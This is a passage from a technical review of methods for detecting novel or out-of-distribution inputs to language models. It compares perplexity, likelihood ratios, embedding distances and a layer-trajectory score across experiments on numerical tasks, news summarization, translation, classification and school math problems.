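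The advantage of the joint score grows with the number of examples. Consider a detector that flags a prompt if neither known function fits all the answers in it. It misses the new function only if the second number equals the first in all n examples or is its opposite in all n, which has probability 2 · (½)ⁿ. A missed prompt ties with the familiar ones, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 1 − (½)ⁿ. That is 0.5 with one example, 0.75 with two, 0.94 with four and 0.999 with ten.

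A language model's perplexity is a joint score of this kind because the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it, although much else also affects perplexity in natural text. In the numerical experiments, errors are also high for familiar functions when there are few examples or the answers are noisy, so a detector has to compare prompts with the same number of examples and the same amount of noise.

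A more serious problem is that new functions produce high errors only when the model fails on them. Above the 120° threshold, the transformers' errors were about the same for functions inside and outside the cap, so a detector based on them would do little better than guessing. A researcher with a list of the training functions could still find the new ones by fitting a function to the examples and measuring its distance from the nearest one on the list, but nobody has such a list for a model trained on the web.

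The changes that are easiest to detect are not always the most harmful. When Garg and colleagues tripled the weights, the answers became about three times as large, which a detector could pick up from the answers alone, but the transformer's error after 40 examples was still only 0.028. Raising a wave's frequency from 1 to above 5 barely changes how often each answer occurs, because a wave of frequency 1 already goes through several cycles over the usual range of x. A detector that checked the answers one at a time would miss this change, yet the transformer's predictions failed at such frequencies.

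### Familiar tokens in reversed roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used a task closer to language. Each prompt has five tokens. The first three follow the pattern ABA or ABB, as in "cup lamp cup", and the last two begin a second example, as in "tree shoe". The model has to complete the second example with the same pattern, so the answer is "tree". The actual tokens were arbitrary symbols, and the models were transformers the size of GPT-2 Small.

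In the most restricted version of the training data, half of the tokens appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. For the test, Li and Webb kept the same rule but swapped the two halves, so every token was in a role it never had in training. If "cup" and "tree" had always been in role A, a test prompt might be "lamp cup lamp shoe tree", with the answer "shoe".

Models trained on the restricted data with a vocabulary of 100 tokens answered almost all ordinary prompts correctly but failed on the reversed ones. Models with larger vocabularies handled the reversed prompts well, even though their training was just as restricted.

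A detector that only counted tokens would score 0.5 on this test. The two patterns are equally common, so both before and after the swap, a prompt is equally likely to contain three tokens from one half of the vocabulary or three from the other. A detector that also used each token's position would score 1.0, because the first token of a reversed prompt never came first in training. But it would flag reversed prompts just as often whether or not the model answered them correctly.

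Li and Webb also looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged the activations at the third token for each pattern. Then they subtracted one pattern's average from a prompt's activations and added the other's. If a model has what Li and Webb call a symbolic mechanism, meaning that it represents the pattern separately from the particular tokens, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern requires. The answer switched in 98% of prompts in models trained without role restrictions, and in almost none when the restriction was complete.

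More varied data generally led to more switching. With two patterns, the rate was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% for 100 and close to 100% from 500 upwards. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate with a 100-token vocabulary from 5% to 95%. These rates were measured when each model first reached 95% accuracy. Models with small vocabularies reached that accuracy without the symbolic mechanism and developed it only after much more training, so accuracy on familiar prompts did not show whether a model was using the mechanism. A simpler network without attention, the component that lets transformers relate tokens to each other, depended on the data in a similar way.

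### Whether small models represent large ones

Models did much worse in the letter-shifting experiments by Zhao and colleagues. They learned three combinations of two operations and failed on the fourth. Models trained on strings of four letters got no answers fully right on strings of two, three, five or six letters. They tended to add or drop letters so that their reasoning matched the length seen in training. Accuracy also fell steadily as the input format became noisier, for example through inserted unknown tokens or deleted letters.

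The changes in length and many of the changes in format are easy to detect. If all the training strings have four letters, a detector can find a string of a different length by counting, and it can find unknown tokens by checking the vocabulary. The fourth combination has neither an unusual length nor an unknown token, so a detector could recognize it as new only from the pairing of the two operations.

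Correct final answers can also hide faulty reasoning. Zhao and colleagues trained models to replace letters and then move them, and tested them on the opposite order. The final answers were all correct because these two operations give the same result in either order, but the written reasoning was all wrong. When the operations were moving the letters and reversing the string, whose order does matter, the answers were wrong too.

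All these experiments used small models trained on numbers or letter strings, which may not represent models trained on web text. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their letter tasks. Both models got everything right on the kinds of problem they were fine-tuned on, but on an unseen combination LLaMA's accuracy was 8.52% and Qwen's was 0.01%. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, both got 0% on one-step problems. On three-step problems, LLaMA got 0% and Qwen got 0.26%.

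This shows that pretraining does not by itself prevent the failures, but it only partly answers the objection. The prompts refer to the operations by codes such as F1 without explaining them, and the pretrained models gave random answers before fine-tuning. A user would normally describe the operation in words, which would let a model use what it learned about alphabets and word games in pretraining. The fine-tuning may also have taught the models to reproduce one narrow kind of text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter tasks may not capture the richness and ambiguity of natural language.

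The training in these letter tasks was also much less varied. The models that failed had learned one to three combinations of operations, whereas the transformers that learned new linear functions had trained on thousands of functions. Web text presumably contains far more kinds of task than either training set. Raventós and colleagues suggest that language models may therefore solve many tasks that differ a lot from their training text, but they say it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and measure their diversity.

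Attempts to connect the two kinds of model have had limited success. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to make their setup more like a language model by sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token, but training barely reduced the loss. Li and Webb's models developed the part of the mechanism that infers a pattern, but not the parts that pretrained language models use to apply it. Experiments in a later section test web-trained models on new rules instead. This avoids the question of whether small models are representative, but the researchers don't know exactly what the training data contained.

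## News and legal texts judged by their probability

Perplexity could in principle reveal new combinations in ordinary prose, as the joint score revealed new functions in the numerical examples. Researchers have tested it on models that summarize news and translate documents, and it often did badly, sometimes worse than guessing.

### How the probability of a text adds up

A language model computes the probability of a text one token at a time. For a text x of N tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

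log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

Every term after the first depends on all the tokens before it, so the score can in principle reflect unusual combinations. "Maple" is a common word, but it is improbable after "label each review as positive or", so its term will be very low. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) relies on this effect. It puts wrong answers into the solved examples in a prompt, on the hypothesis that they contradict patterns in the training data and therefore raise the perplexity.

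In practice, a new combination can still go unnoticed because most of the sum comes from fluent text, as in the earlier example of ten strange tokens among 1,000. A rare surname elsewhere in the prompt may lower the total as much as the new combination does. Leaving out perplexity's division by the number of tokens can make detection worse. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tried the undivided sum with paragraph-length film reviews as the reference and reviews of one or two sentences as the new texts. The AUROC was close to 0, probably because short texts have fewer terms in the sum and so a higher total probability.

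A detector that uses perplexity can also fail when the model has learned to predict varied text, because the model spreads its probability over many continuations and gives even familiar text a fairly low probability. Suppose each token of a familiar text has a probability of one in 50, which makes the perplexity 50. A new text of 20 tokens begins with five that each have a probability of one in 1,000. The other 15 repeat earlier tokens so predictably that each has a probability of one in two. The new text's perplexity is only about 9.5, so the detector would rate it as more familiar than the first text.

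The novelty may also lie in the answer. For a prompt x and an answer y,

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

and the probability of the prompt is only the first term. "What is 4,817 times 6,093?" is about as ordinary as any other multiplication question, even if no training document contains the answer. A detector can use the second term instead, but it doesn't have the correct answer when a user types the question. It has to score the answer that the model wrote, and a model can give a high probability to a wrong answer.

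### A summarizer trained on BBC news

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues tested the perplexity of the model's own answer. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a pretrained summarization model, on BBC articles with short summaries and used these articles as the reference distribution. The new inputs were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a collection of articles from 38 news publishers, personal stories from Reddit, and two sets of online conversations.

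On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.665 for the 38 publishers and between 0.800 and 0.909 for the conversations and Reddit stories. Perplexity could therefore detect a change from news to chat, but was much less reliable for a change from one news publisher to another. Averaging perplexity over ten runs with dropout, which helped with some of the SCAN commands, raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail only to 0.497.

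Some of the model's summaries were useless. It gave the same one, "All images are copyrighted," for an article about a man who fled from police into a creek and another about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. A stock sentence like this can have a high probability regardless of the article, so a bad summary can have low perplexity.

Ren and colleagues also computed two embeddings for each example by averaging the model's activations over the tokens of the article and over those of the summary. They measured the squared Mahalanobis distance of each embedding from the BBC data, then subtracted its distance from a broad collection of web pages:

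relative distance = D²(z; μ, S) − D²(z; μ₀, S₀)

Here μ and S are the mean and covariance of the BBC embeddings, and μ₀ and S₀ are those of the web embeddings. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 for article embeddings and from 0.944 to 0.958 for summary embeddings. A simple classifier trained to tell BBC articles from web pages by their embeddings reached 0.997. The model's activations contained information about the articles' source that was not apparent from the perplexity of its summaries.

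Averaging over tokens may discard some of this information. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaced the average with a method that uses the individual token embeddings. For a summarizer trained on the same BBC data, this reduced the false positive rate at 95% recall from 27.84% to 4.67%. For a translator, the rate only fell from 77.08% to 70.37%, so a detector that caught nearly all the new texts would still flag most of the familiar ones.

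### Legal texts with familiar words

An experiment by Ren and colleagues shows why translation can be harder. They trained a model on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a standard translation dataset, and tested it on text from other sources. The table shows what share of the distinct words in a sample of each source also appear in a sample of the training data. It also shows how well two detectors separated each source from held-out text of the same kind as the training data, and the translations' average score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality where higher is better.

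| Source | Words shared with training data | AUROC, output perplexity | AUROC, relative distance of input | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out text of the training kind | 45.4% | – | – | 0.674 |
| Law | 48.8% | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| Medicine | 33.5% | 0.363 | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| Information technology | 35.9% | 0.343 | 0.959 | 0.588 |
| Film and television subtitles | 38.6% | 0.359 | 0.969 | 0.552 |
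| Koran | 32.6% | 0.657 | 0.957 | 0.491 |

No method detected the legal texts. The best AUROC among the nine scores in the main comparison, including two from separate tools that estimate translation quality, was 0.511. The researchers suggest that vocabulary may be part of the reason, since the legal texts shared more single words with the training data than any other source, including the held-out text. For runs of four words, the overlap was 1.1%, compared with 1.3% for the held-out text. But word overlap does not explain all the results, because the relative distance identified the subtitles more reliably than the medical texts, even though the subtitles shared more words with the training data.

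The legal texts are an example of domain shift, meaning that they come from a different source and cover different subjects. They show that detectors can miss a new source when its words are familiar. But they don't directly test whether detectors miss new combinations of familiar words, because they weren't built to contain such combinations.

Failing to flag the legal texts did no harm, because the model translated them better than it translated any other source. The low AUROCs for information technology and subtitles are more worrying, because translations of these sources were worse on average than those of familiar text but tended to have lower perplexity. Reversing the score would correct this but make it fail on the Koran, and a user wouldn't know in advance whether to reverse it.

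Perplexity was more useful for comparing outputs within one source. Ren and colleagues compared rankings by low perplexity and by quality using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For translations, τ was 0.309 on the held-out text and 0.389 on the legal texts. For summaries, where human ratings measured quality, τ fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on one of the sets of conversations.

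When the sources were mixed, combining the two kinds of score worked better than using perplexity alone. The combined score was the sum of an example's percentile ranks for perplexity and relative distance among all the examples. Its correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.415, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone, and its correlation with translation quality was 0.361, compared with 0.286. These correlations are still modest. A system that abstained on the examples with the highest combined scores would remove bad outputs earlier than one using perplexity alone, but it would also discard some good ones.

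### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues studied classification, where it is easier to say which kind of detector should work. They divide a text's features into semantic ones, which help determine the right label, and background ones, which do not. If a classifier for film reviews receives book reviews, background words such as "movie" are replaced by words such as "book", but "beautifully" still suggests a positive review. If a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, the shift is semantic, because the request belongs to a class the system has never learned.

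Write φ_s for the semantic features and assume that they are independent of the background features. Then

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s(x) | y) · p(y)

and the background features drop out. A classifier's confidence in its label y should therefore respond to semantic shift and ignore background shift, whereas the probability of the whole text responds to both. The researchers tested this with a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier and the perplexity of the input under a fine-tuned GPT-2.

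The results mostly fitted the theory. Perplexity was the better detector on 11 of 12 background shifts. Its AUROC was 0.987 when short film reviews were the reference and Yelp business reviews were the new texts, compared with 0.575 for the classifier's confidence. Confidence did better on unseen categories of news stories (0.789, compared with 0.602 for perplexity) and Wikipedia articles (0.888, compared with 0.754).

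The classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% for the reviews it was trained on. So perplexity almost perfectly detected a change that did not reduce accuracy, while the classifier's confidence stayed high on texts it could handle. For a developer who wants to prevent mistakes, the lower AUROC of the classifier's confidence is more appropriate here.

Both detectors did much worse on examples designed to expose weaknesses in a model. In one set, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The reference data are ordinary pairs. In some of the new pairs, the sentences contradict each other through one pair of opposites, as in "The river is deep" and "The river is shallow". These pairs test combinations more closely than the legal texts do, because they put familiar words in a simple relation. Perplexity had an AUROC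 of 0.045 on them, and the classifier's confidence had 0.553. Perplexity scored 0.275 on pairs that require reasoning about numbers, and 0.196 on pairs in which the first sentence ends with "and true is true" repeated five times.

Arora and colleagues attribute the detector's tendency to rate most of the new pairs as more familiar than the ordinary ones to repetition. Once the model has read the first sentence, it can easily predict a near copy, even if the one changed word reverses the meaning. Yet a simple classifier that used only the words in each pair, and had trained on examples of the new data, scored above 0.97 on all three sets. The new pairs had obvious surface features, but a detector needed information about which ones to use.

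Edited film reviews were harder to detect. People had changed as few words as possible to reverse each review's sentiment. Perplexity scored 0.535, the classifier's confidence 0.637, and the detector trained on the edited reviews 0.775. Most of each review stayed the same, so most of the terms in its log-probability did too.

The researchers left out inputs meant for a different task because users usually know what a system is for. That assumption doesn't hold for a general-purpose chatbot, where users change the task all the time. The instruction also determines which features are semantic. When a user wants dishwasher reviews sorted into positive and negative, praise is semantic and a mention of the price is mostly background. Under the maple-and-birch rule, the mention of the price becomes semantic, even though the reviews are the same.

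### Comparing two probabilities

Zhang and Wischik's argument, from the first section, was that a detector should compare the input's probability under the familiar distribution with its probability under some other distribution. The remedies for misleading probabilities differ mainly in what they use for the other distribution. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a background model trained on randomly altered copies of the familiar data. If both models find the background of an input equally predictable, it cancels out of

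novelty score = log r(x) − log p(x)

where r is the background model and p is the model of the familiar data. This improved detection on images and genetic sequences.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why such a ratio helps. If texts come from a distribution Q, their average log-probability under p is

E[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

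The divergence KL(Q ‖ p) measures how badly p describes Q, and the entropy H(Q) measures how varied texts from Q are. Suppose p describes the familiar texts perfectly and their entropy is 40, so their average log-probability is −40. If new texts have a divergence of 10 but an entropy of only 20, their average log-probability is −(10 + 20) = −30, which is higher than that of the familiar texts.

This can affect nearly every text, not just the average. Let μ be the difference between the two averages, here 10, and let σ² be the sum of the two variances. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random new text has a higher probability than a random familiar one at least 1 − σ²/μ² of the time. If each variance is 10, this happens at least 80% of the time, so a detector that flags improbable texts has an AUROC of at most 0.2.

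With a ratio, the entropy cancels, and the average novelty score is

KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(Q ‖ r)

If the background model's divergence from both kinds of text is 15, the familiar texts average −15 and the new ones −5, so the new texts now score higher. The correction still fails if the background model's divergence from the new texts is above 25, because their average then falls below that of the familiar texts again.

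A compression program can also take the place of the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, subtract the compressed length L(x) of an input from its negative log-probability:

novelty score = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both quantities are in bits per dimension, so simple inputs no longer look familiar just because they are easy to predict. The researchers tested only images. With a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the correction raised the AUROC for photographs of house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. For photographs of other everyday objects, a second type of model's AUROC rose only from 0.526 to 0.535.

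They suggest that text compressors could serve the same purpose. A compressor might well help with "and true is true", which compresses easily when repeated, but it probably wouldn't help much with the maple-and-birch prompt, which should compress about as well as an ordinary request of the same length.

### A background for a model trained on the web

For fine-tuned language models, there is an obvious candidate for the background. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the same model before fine-tuning:

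S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The pretrained model represents human language in general, and the fine-tuned model represents the narrower familiar data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on posts from internet newsgroups and used short film reviews as new texts. In distinguishing the reviews from the posts, the fine-tuned model's probability alone had an AUROC of 0.008, and the ratio of the two models' probabilities had an AUROC of 1.000. They attribute the first result to the reviews being much shorter than the posts. Part of the ratio's advantage may therefore come from correcting for length.

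Commands to a voice assistant are closer to ordinary-looking prompts. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model without the commands for checking the weather and booking restaurants, then treated those commands as new. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.993. On a collection with 150 familiar kinds of request, it raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917, but a method that used the labels of those requests reached 0.982. On spam text messages, the ratio did worse than plain probability, lowering the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.866. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, so the pretrained model describes their messages poorly.

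The same paper calculates the ratio separately for the question alone and for the model's answer given the question. The model is MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics. The familiar inputs are school mathematics problems, and the new inputs are general questions. The table shows the AUROC of each ratio.

| New questions | Question alone | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|
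| SQuAD, about encyclopedia passages | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| PIQA, everyday physical problems | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The scores in the first column are either very good or strongly reversed, depending on where the questions come from. Scores based on the answers were more consistent because MetaMath often responded to general questions with irrelevant calculations or repeated sentences. At 95% recall on SQuAD, the answer score still flagged 97% of the mathematics problems. It could also flag general questions that MetaMath had answered sensibly, since such answers are more probable under the original Llama 2.

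This approach doesn't work if the question is whether a prompt is new relative to the web data. The pretrained model is then the model under test, so its probability is divided by itself and the ratio is 1 for every prompt. Using a smaller or older web-trained model as the background would make the ratio vary, but the ratio might mostly reflect which texts a larger model predicts better. Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier detector whose background model was trained on random combinations of words. Dividing by that model's probability would remove the effect of word frequency and leave the effect of how the words are combined. This could help detect compositional novelty, but most of the remaining score would probably come from grammar and common phrases, which a strange request in good English also has.

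Li and colleagues criticised detectors built on classifiers, but they also argue that detectors built on generative models have clear limitations. Recent work on language models mostly uses perplexity for more limited purposes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* uses it to compare how far different transformations move a statement from the training data, and reaches the same main conclusions when it counts word sequences instead. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses perplexity as one of four measures of the difference between sets of prompts, across 192 pairs of familiar and new settings. A difference too small to identify any single prompt as new can still show up in the average over a large set.

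*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, finding texts that were in a model's training data. A detector that relies on probability alone can mistake predictable new text for training text. The paper corrects for this with the entropy of the model's predictions, so that a low loss counts differently depending on how predictable the text was. The method needs no second model, so there is no background to choose. But even a perfect detector would only establish whether a text was in the training data, and most ordinary prompts were not.

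## Mathematics problems judged by their embeddings

Distances between embeddings often showed that news articles came from a new source when perplexity did not. They are much less reliable for mathematics problems, where changing a few symbols can change the method needed and unrelated questions can have the same answer.

### What averaging loses

A transformer produces a vector for every token at each of its layers. Most detectors need one vector for the whole text, and the usual way to get it is to take the average. If hₜ is the vector of token t and the text has T tokens, the embedding is

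z = (1/T) · Σₜ hₜ

If a token had the same vector wherever it appeared, the average of a text's token vectors would depend only on each token's share of the text. The average would not preserve the order of the tokens, so it would lose the information about which numbers are grouped together. For example, the expressions (8 − 3) × 2 and 8 − (3 × 2) contain the same seven tokens, so their averages would be identical, although the first equals 10 and the second equals 2.

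Dividing by T also removes most of the information about the number of steps. Let "2" have the vector (1, 0) and "+" the vector (0, 1). The average vector is then (4/7, 3/7) for a sum of four twos and (40/79, 39/79) for a sum of 40 twos. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.99, although one sum takes three additions and the other takes 39.

Real transformers lose less than this because their token vectors are contextual. The model computes each vector from the token and the text around it, so the 3 in (8 − 3) × 2 has a different vector from the 3 in 8 − (3 × 2). An average of these vectors therefore keeps some information about order and grouping. How much depends on the layer, since the earliest layers have combined little information across tokens, and on what training required the model to represent. Averaging can still dilute a local difference. If one vector in a 100-token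 problem changes and the others barely move, the average shifts by about a hundredth of that change.

### Similar symbols, different mathematics

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, give a toy example in which embedding similarity ranks problems in the wrong order. They compared three expressions with "2+3+4=?". A person would judge "8-0+9=?" the most similar, but it had the lowest cosine similarity, at 0.65. A long expression with four multiplications of three-digit numbers had 0.78, and the algebraic product "x^2*y^3*x^4=?" had 0.83.

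Wang and colleagues' main explanation is that "8-0+9=?" shares fewer tokens with the original sum. Character counts only partly support this. If we represent each expression by its character counts, the cosine similarity with "2+3+4=?" is 0.50 for "8-0+9=?" and 0.67 for the long expression, which matches their order by embedding similarity. But the algebraic product gets only 0.35, so shared characters can't explain why its embedding was the closest of the three. Its embedding may have been closer partly because the product contains 2, 3 and 4 in the same order as the sum.

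A larger test used MATH, a collection of difficult problems from five subjects, including algebra and geometry. Wang and colleagues embedded the problems with SimCSE, a model built to represent whole sentences. They took each subject in turn as the reference, computed the mean and covariance of the embeddings for half of its problems, and used the Mahalanobis distance to separate the other half from each of the other subjects. Across the 20 pairings, the AUROC ranged from 38.0% to 89.3%, and it was below 60% for seven of them.

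The result also depended on which subject was the reference. With algebra as the reference, the AUROC for detecting counting and probability problems was 80.0%, but with the roles reversed it was 50.0%, no better than chance. This is possibly because the counting and probability problems are more varied, so algebra problems fall within their normal spread.

Every other subject was fairly easy to detect when precalculus was the reference, with AUROCs of 79% or more, so Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that embeddings can't distinguish mathematical subjects. Subject is also only a rough stand-in for what is new about a problem, since an algebra problem and a number theory problem may need the same steps. The results show that a developer would need to test these distances on the particular kind of new problem before relying on them, but developers usually don't know what kind that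 will be.

### Answers made of the same few tokens

A detector can also use the embedding of the model's answer. For Ren and colleagues' news summaries, this worked better than using the embedding of the article. Mathematical answers are much less informative because most of them are short numbers. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Wang and colleagues list four MATH problems from four different subjects that all have the answer 1.

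They call this pattern collapse, meaning that answers to different problems fall in the same small region of the embedding space. This happens partly because different problems can have exactly the same answer, and partly because even different numbers consist of the same digits and a few symbols, such as a decimal point or a root sign. The numbers 1,289 and 9,821 are far apart, but if the tokenizer splits them into single digits, they contain the same four tokens.

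Wang and colleagues measured the overlap by counting the tokens in the answers to seven kinds of mathematics problem. On average, a set of 5,422 tokens contained only 58 different ones, compared with 1,959 in translations with a similar total and 2,142 in summaries. In easy arithmetic, 16,136 tokens included 14 different ones.

Wang and colleagues repeated the MATH test with embeddings of the full solutions that come with the dataset, which contain more than the final number. The average AUROC over the 20 pairings rose only from 68.7% to 70.6%, and individual values still ranged from 40.2% to 92.4%. So the small number of tokens in the answers is not the only difficulty. Another may be that solutions in algebra and number theory read alike.

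### Following an answer through the layers

Wang and colleagues instead looked at how the embedding changes inside the model. Even if the final embeddings of all answers fall in the same region, the paths that lead there may differ. They fine-tuned the 32-layer version of Llama 2 on MultiArith, a set of school word problems that combine two operations. For example, one problem gives the number of bags filled on two days and the number of cans in each bag, and asks for the total number of cans.

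For familiar problems, the embedding of the answer changed little from layer to layer until about the 20th layer, then changed more for a few layers and settled again. For new problems, the changes stayed large until the end. Wang and colleagues call the familiar pattern early stabilization. They think the model has mostly finished reasoning about a familiar problem by the later layers, but has not finished with a new one and switches to a more or less random number.

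Their detector, the trajectory volatility score or TV score, first runs the reference problems through the model. At each layer l it averages the token vectors of every answer and computes the mean and covariance of these averages. For a new problem, it then calculates fₗ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the answer's average at that layer. The score is the average size of the change in this distance between neighbouring layers:

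TV = (1/L) · Σₗ |fₗ − fₗ₋₁|

Suppose a familiar problem has the distances 10, 11, 12, 12 and 12 at five successive layers. The changes are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.5. A new problem has the distances 10, 14, 9, 15 and 12. The changes are 4, 5, 6 and 3, so the score is 4.5. Both problems start at 10 and end at 12, so a detector using only the first or the last layer could not distinguish them.

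Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of new problem. Near shifts came from five other sets of school word problems, and far shifts came from the five subjects in MATH. They repeated the experiment with GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUROC in percent. Perplexity is calculated on the model's answer. The input embedding comes from the first layer and the output embedding from the last.

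| Detector | Llama 2, far | Llama 2, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 85.6 | 59.4 | 80.8 | 73.7 |
| Input embedding | 75.9 | 60.3 | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| Output embedding | 74.9 | 44.5 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| TV score | 98.8 | 92.6 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| TV score, smoothed | 93.3 | 57.0 | 96.5 | 94.2 |

On the near shifts with Llama 2, perplexity and the input embedding were only slightly better than guessing, and the output embedding was worse. The TV score reached 92.6%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new problems, it wrongly flagged 28.4% of the familiar ones on average. Most of these errors came from one set of addition and subtraction problems, where the error rate was 82.6%. The error rate on the other four sets was between 12.9% and 17.4%.

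GPT2-XL's input embeddings reached 83.2% on the same near shifts where Llama 2's reached 60.3%, although both detectors averaged token vectors from the same problems. So averaging and the nature of mathematical text can't fully account for Llama 2's low score, and the model that supplies the vectors must matter a good deal.

The comparison also favours the TV score because the score uses every layer, while each of the other embedding detectors uses a single layer at one end of the model. A plain Mahalanobis distance from a middle layer might have captured some of the same information, but the main comparison does not include one. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement comes from measuring change between layers and how much comes from using the middle layers at all.

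### Small datasets and a loose definition of new

MultiArith contains only 600 problems, of which Wang and colleagues used 360 for training and 240 for testing. They fine-tuned Llama 2 for 10,000 steps with eight problems per step, so they repeated each training problem about 220 times. This repetition may make the contrast between familiar and new problems sharper than it would be in a model with broad training.

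The small number of problems also affects the distances. Llama 2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer than 600 examples has no inverse in that many dimensions. A detector therefore needs some adjustment to compute the Mahalanobis distance, and its scores may depend on which one it uses.

The smoothed version of the score was meant to reduce the influence of outlying layers. It applies the same calculation to differences between the embeddings of neighbouring layers, or to differences of those differences, up to five times over. Smoothing raised the AUROC for GPT2-XL on the far shifts from 93.5% to 96.5%, but lowered it for Llama 2 on the near shifts from 92.6% to 57.0%. Even 57.0% is a favourable figure, because Wang and colleagues report the best of the five levels of smoothing. On two of the five near sets, the smoothed score's AUROC was below 50%.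 The method needs testing on more models before anyone relies on it, because a modest change can make it fail this badly.

Wang and colleagues support their approach with a theorem that when all answers end at the same point, two problems are more likely to differ in how much their embeddings change along the way. But the proof assumes that the embeddings at different layers are independent, whereas a transformer computes each layer from the one before. The theorem also applies to any two problems, so only the experiments support the claim that new problems have higher scores.

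Wang and colleagues could not search Llama 2's pretraining data for the new problems because the data are not public. They instead counted a dataset as out of distribution if it was beyond the model's abilities before fine-tuning. At that stage, GPT2-XL solved none of the problems they tried, and Llama 2 solved at most 3.3% of any set.

This criterion uses failure as evidence of novelty. One of the near sets has single-step problems, such as how many bottle caps remain after someone takes 26 from 30. Web text must contain many problems like that, and a model may fail on them only because its answers aren't in the expected form. Wang and colleagues also report this check only for the ten new datasets. The base model might have done just as badly on MultiArith, which would then count as out of distribution too.

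The experiment is easier to interpret with MultiArith as the reference distribution. The near sets come from different sources than MultiArith, and some need a different number of steps. They also differ in wording and in the size of the numbers, and the results don't show which of these differences affect the TV score. A test that kept the wording fixed and changed only the number of operations would be more informative about compositional novelty.

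A high TV score is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores and whether each answer contained the correct number, and got a Kendall's τ of about 0.16 for Llama 2 on both kinds of shift. This was roughly twice the best result of the other detectors, but still close to zero. Both models are also old, and a current model would easily solve most of these school problems. It is unclear whether a problem that is new but easy would still produce large changes in the later layers.

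### Whether distance and uncertainty measure the right thing

Like earlier detectors, the TV score assumes that new inputs produce unusual patterns inside a model. Li and colleagues, who found that a classifier could represent dogs much as it represented cats, argue that this assumption is often false and that better formulas won't solve the problem. They tested how much better a detector could do with information that real detectors lack.

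Li and colleagues took four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and three collections of new images. For each pairing of classifier and collection, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to separate the embeddings of familiar and new images from examples of both. A real detector has no examples of the new images, so they treat the oracle's performance as an estimate of the best that any detector could do with those embeddings. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly, so the embeddings either lacked the necessary information or held it in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

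The oracle still did much better than the Mahalanobis distance, so some useful information was present that the distance didn't use. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and only a few of them may separate familiar images from a given kind of new one. When Li and colleagues used examples of the new images to pick the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on the others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't know which directions to keep.

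These problems shrank slowly as models got larger. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was trained on internet-scale data, and its oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation on the hardest collection.

They object to output uncertainty because a model can be unsure which label is right for a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and the classifiers were much less certain about these than about other familiar photographs. Uncertainty separated these photographs from new images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence.

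Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Li and colleagues include one language experiment, with a BART model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Thresholds on the uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs also accepted at least 95% of pairs drawn from image captions. But those pairs use the same three labels, so the model's confidence may often have been justified. The same thresholds accepted 83% to 88% of examples adapted from a question-answering dataset, which is a clearer failure because the task had changed.

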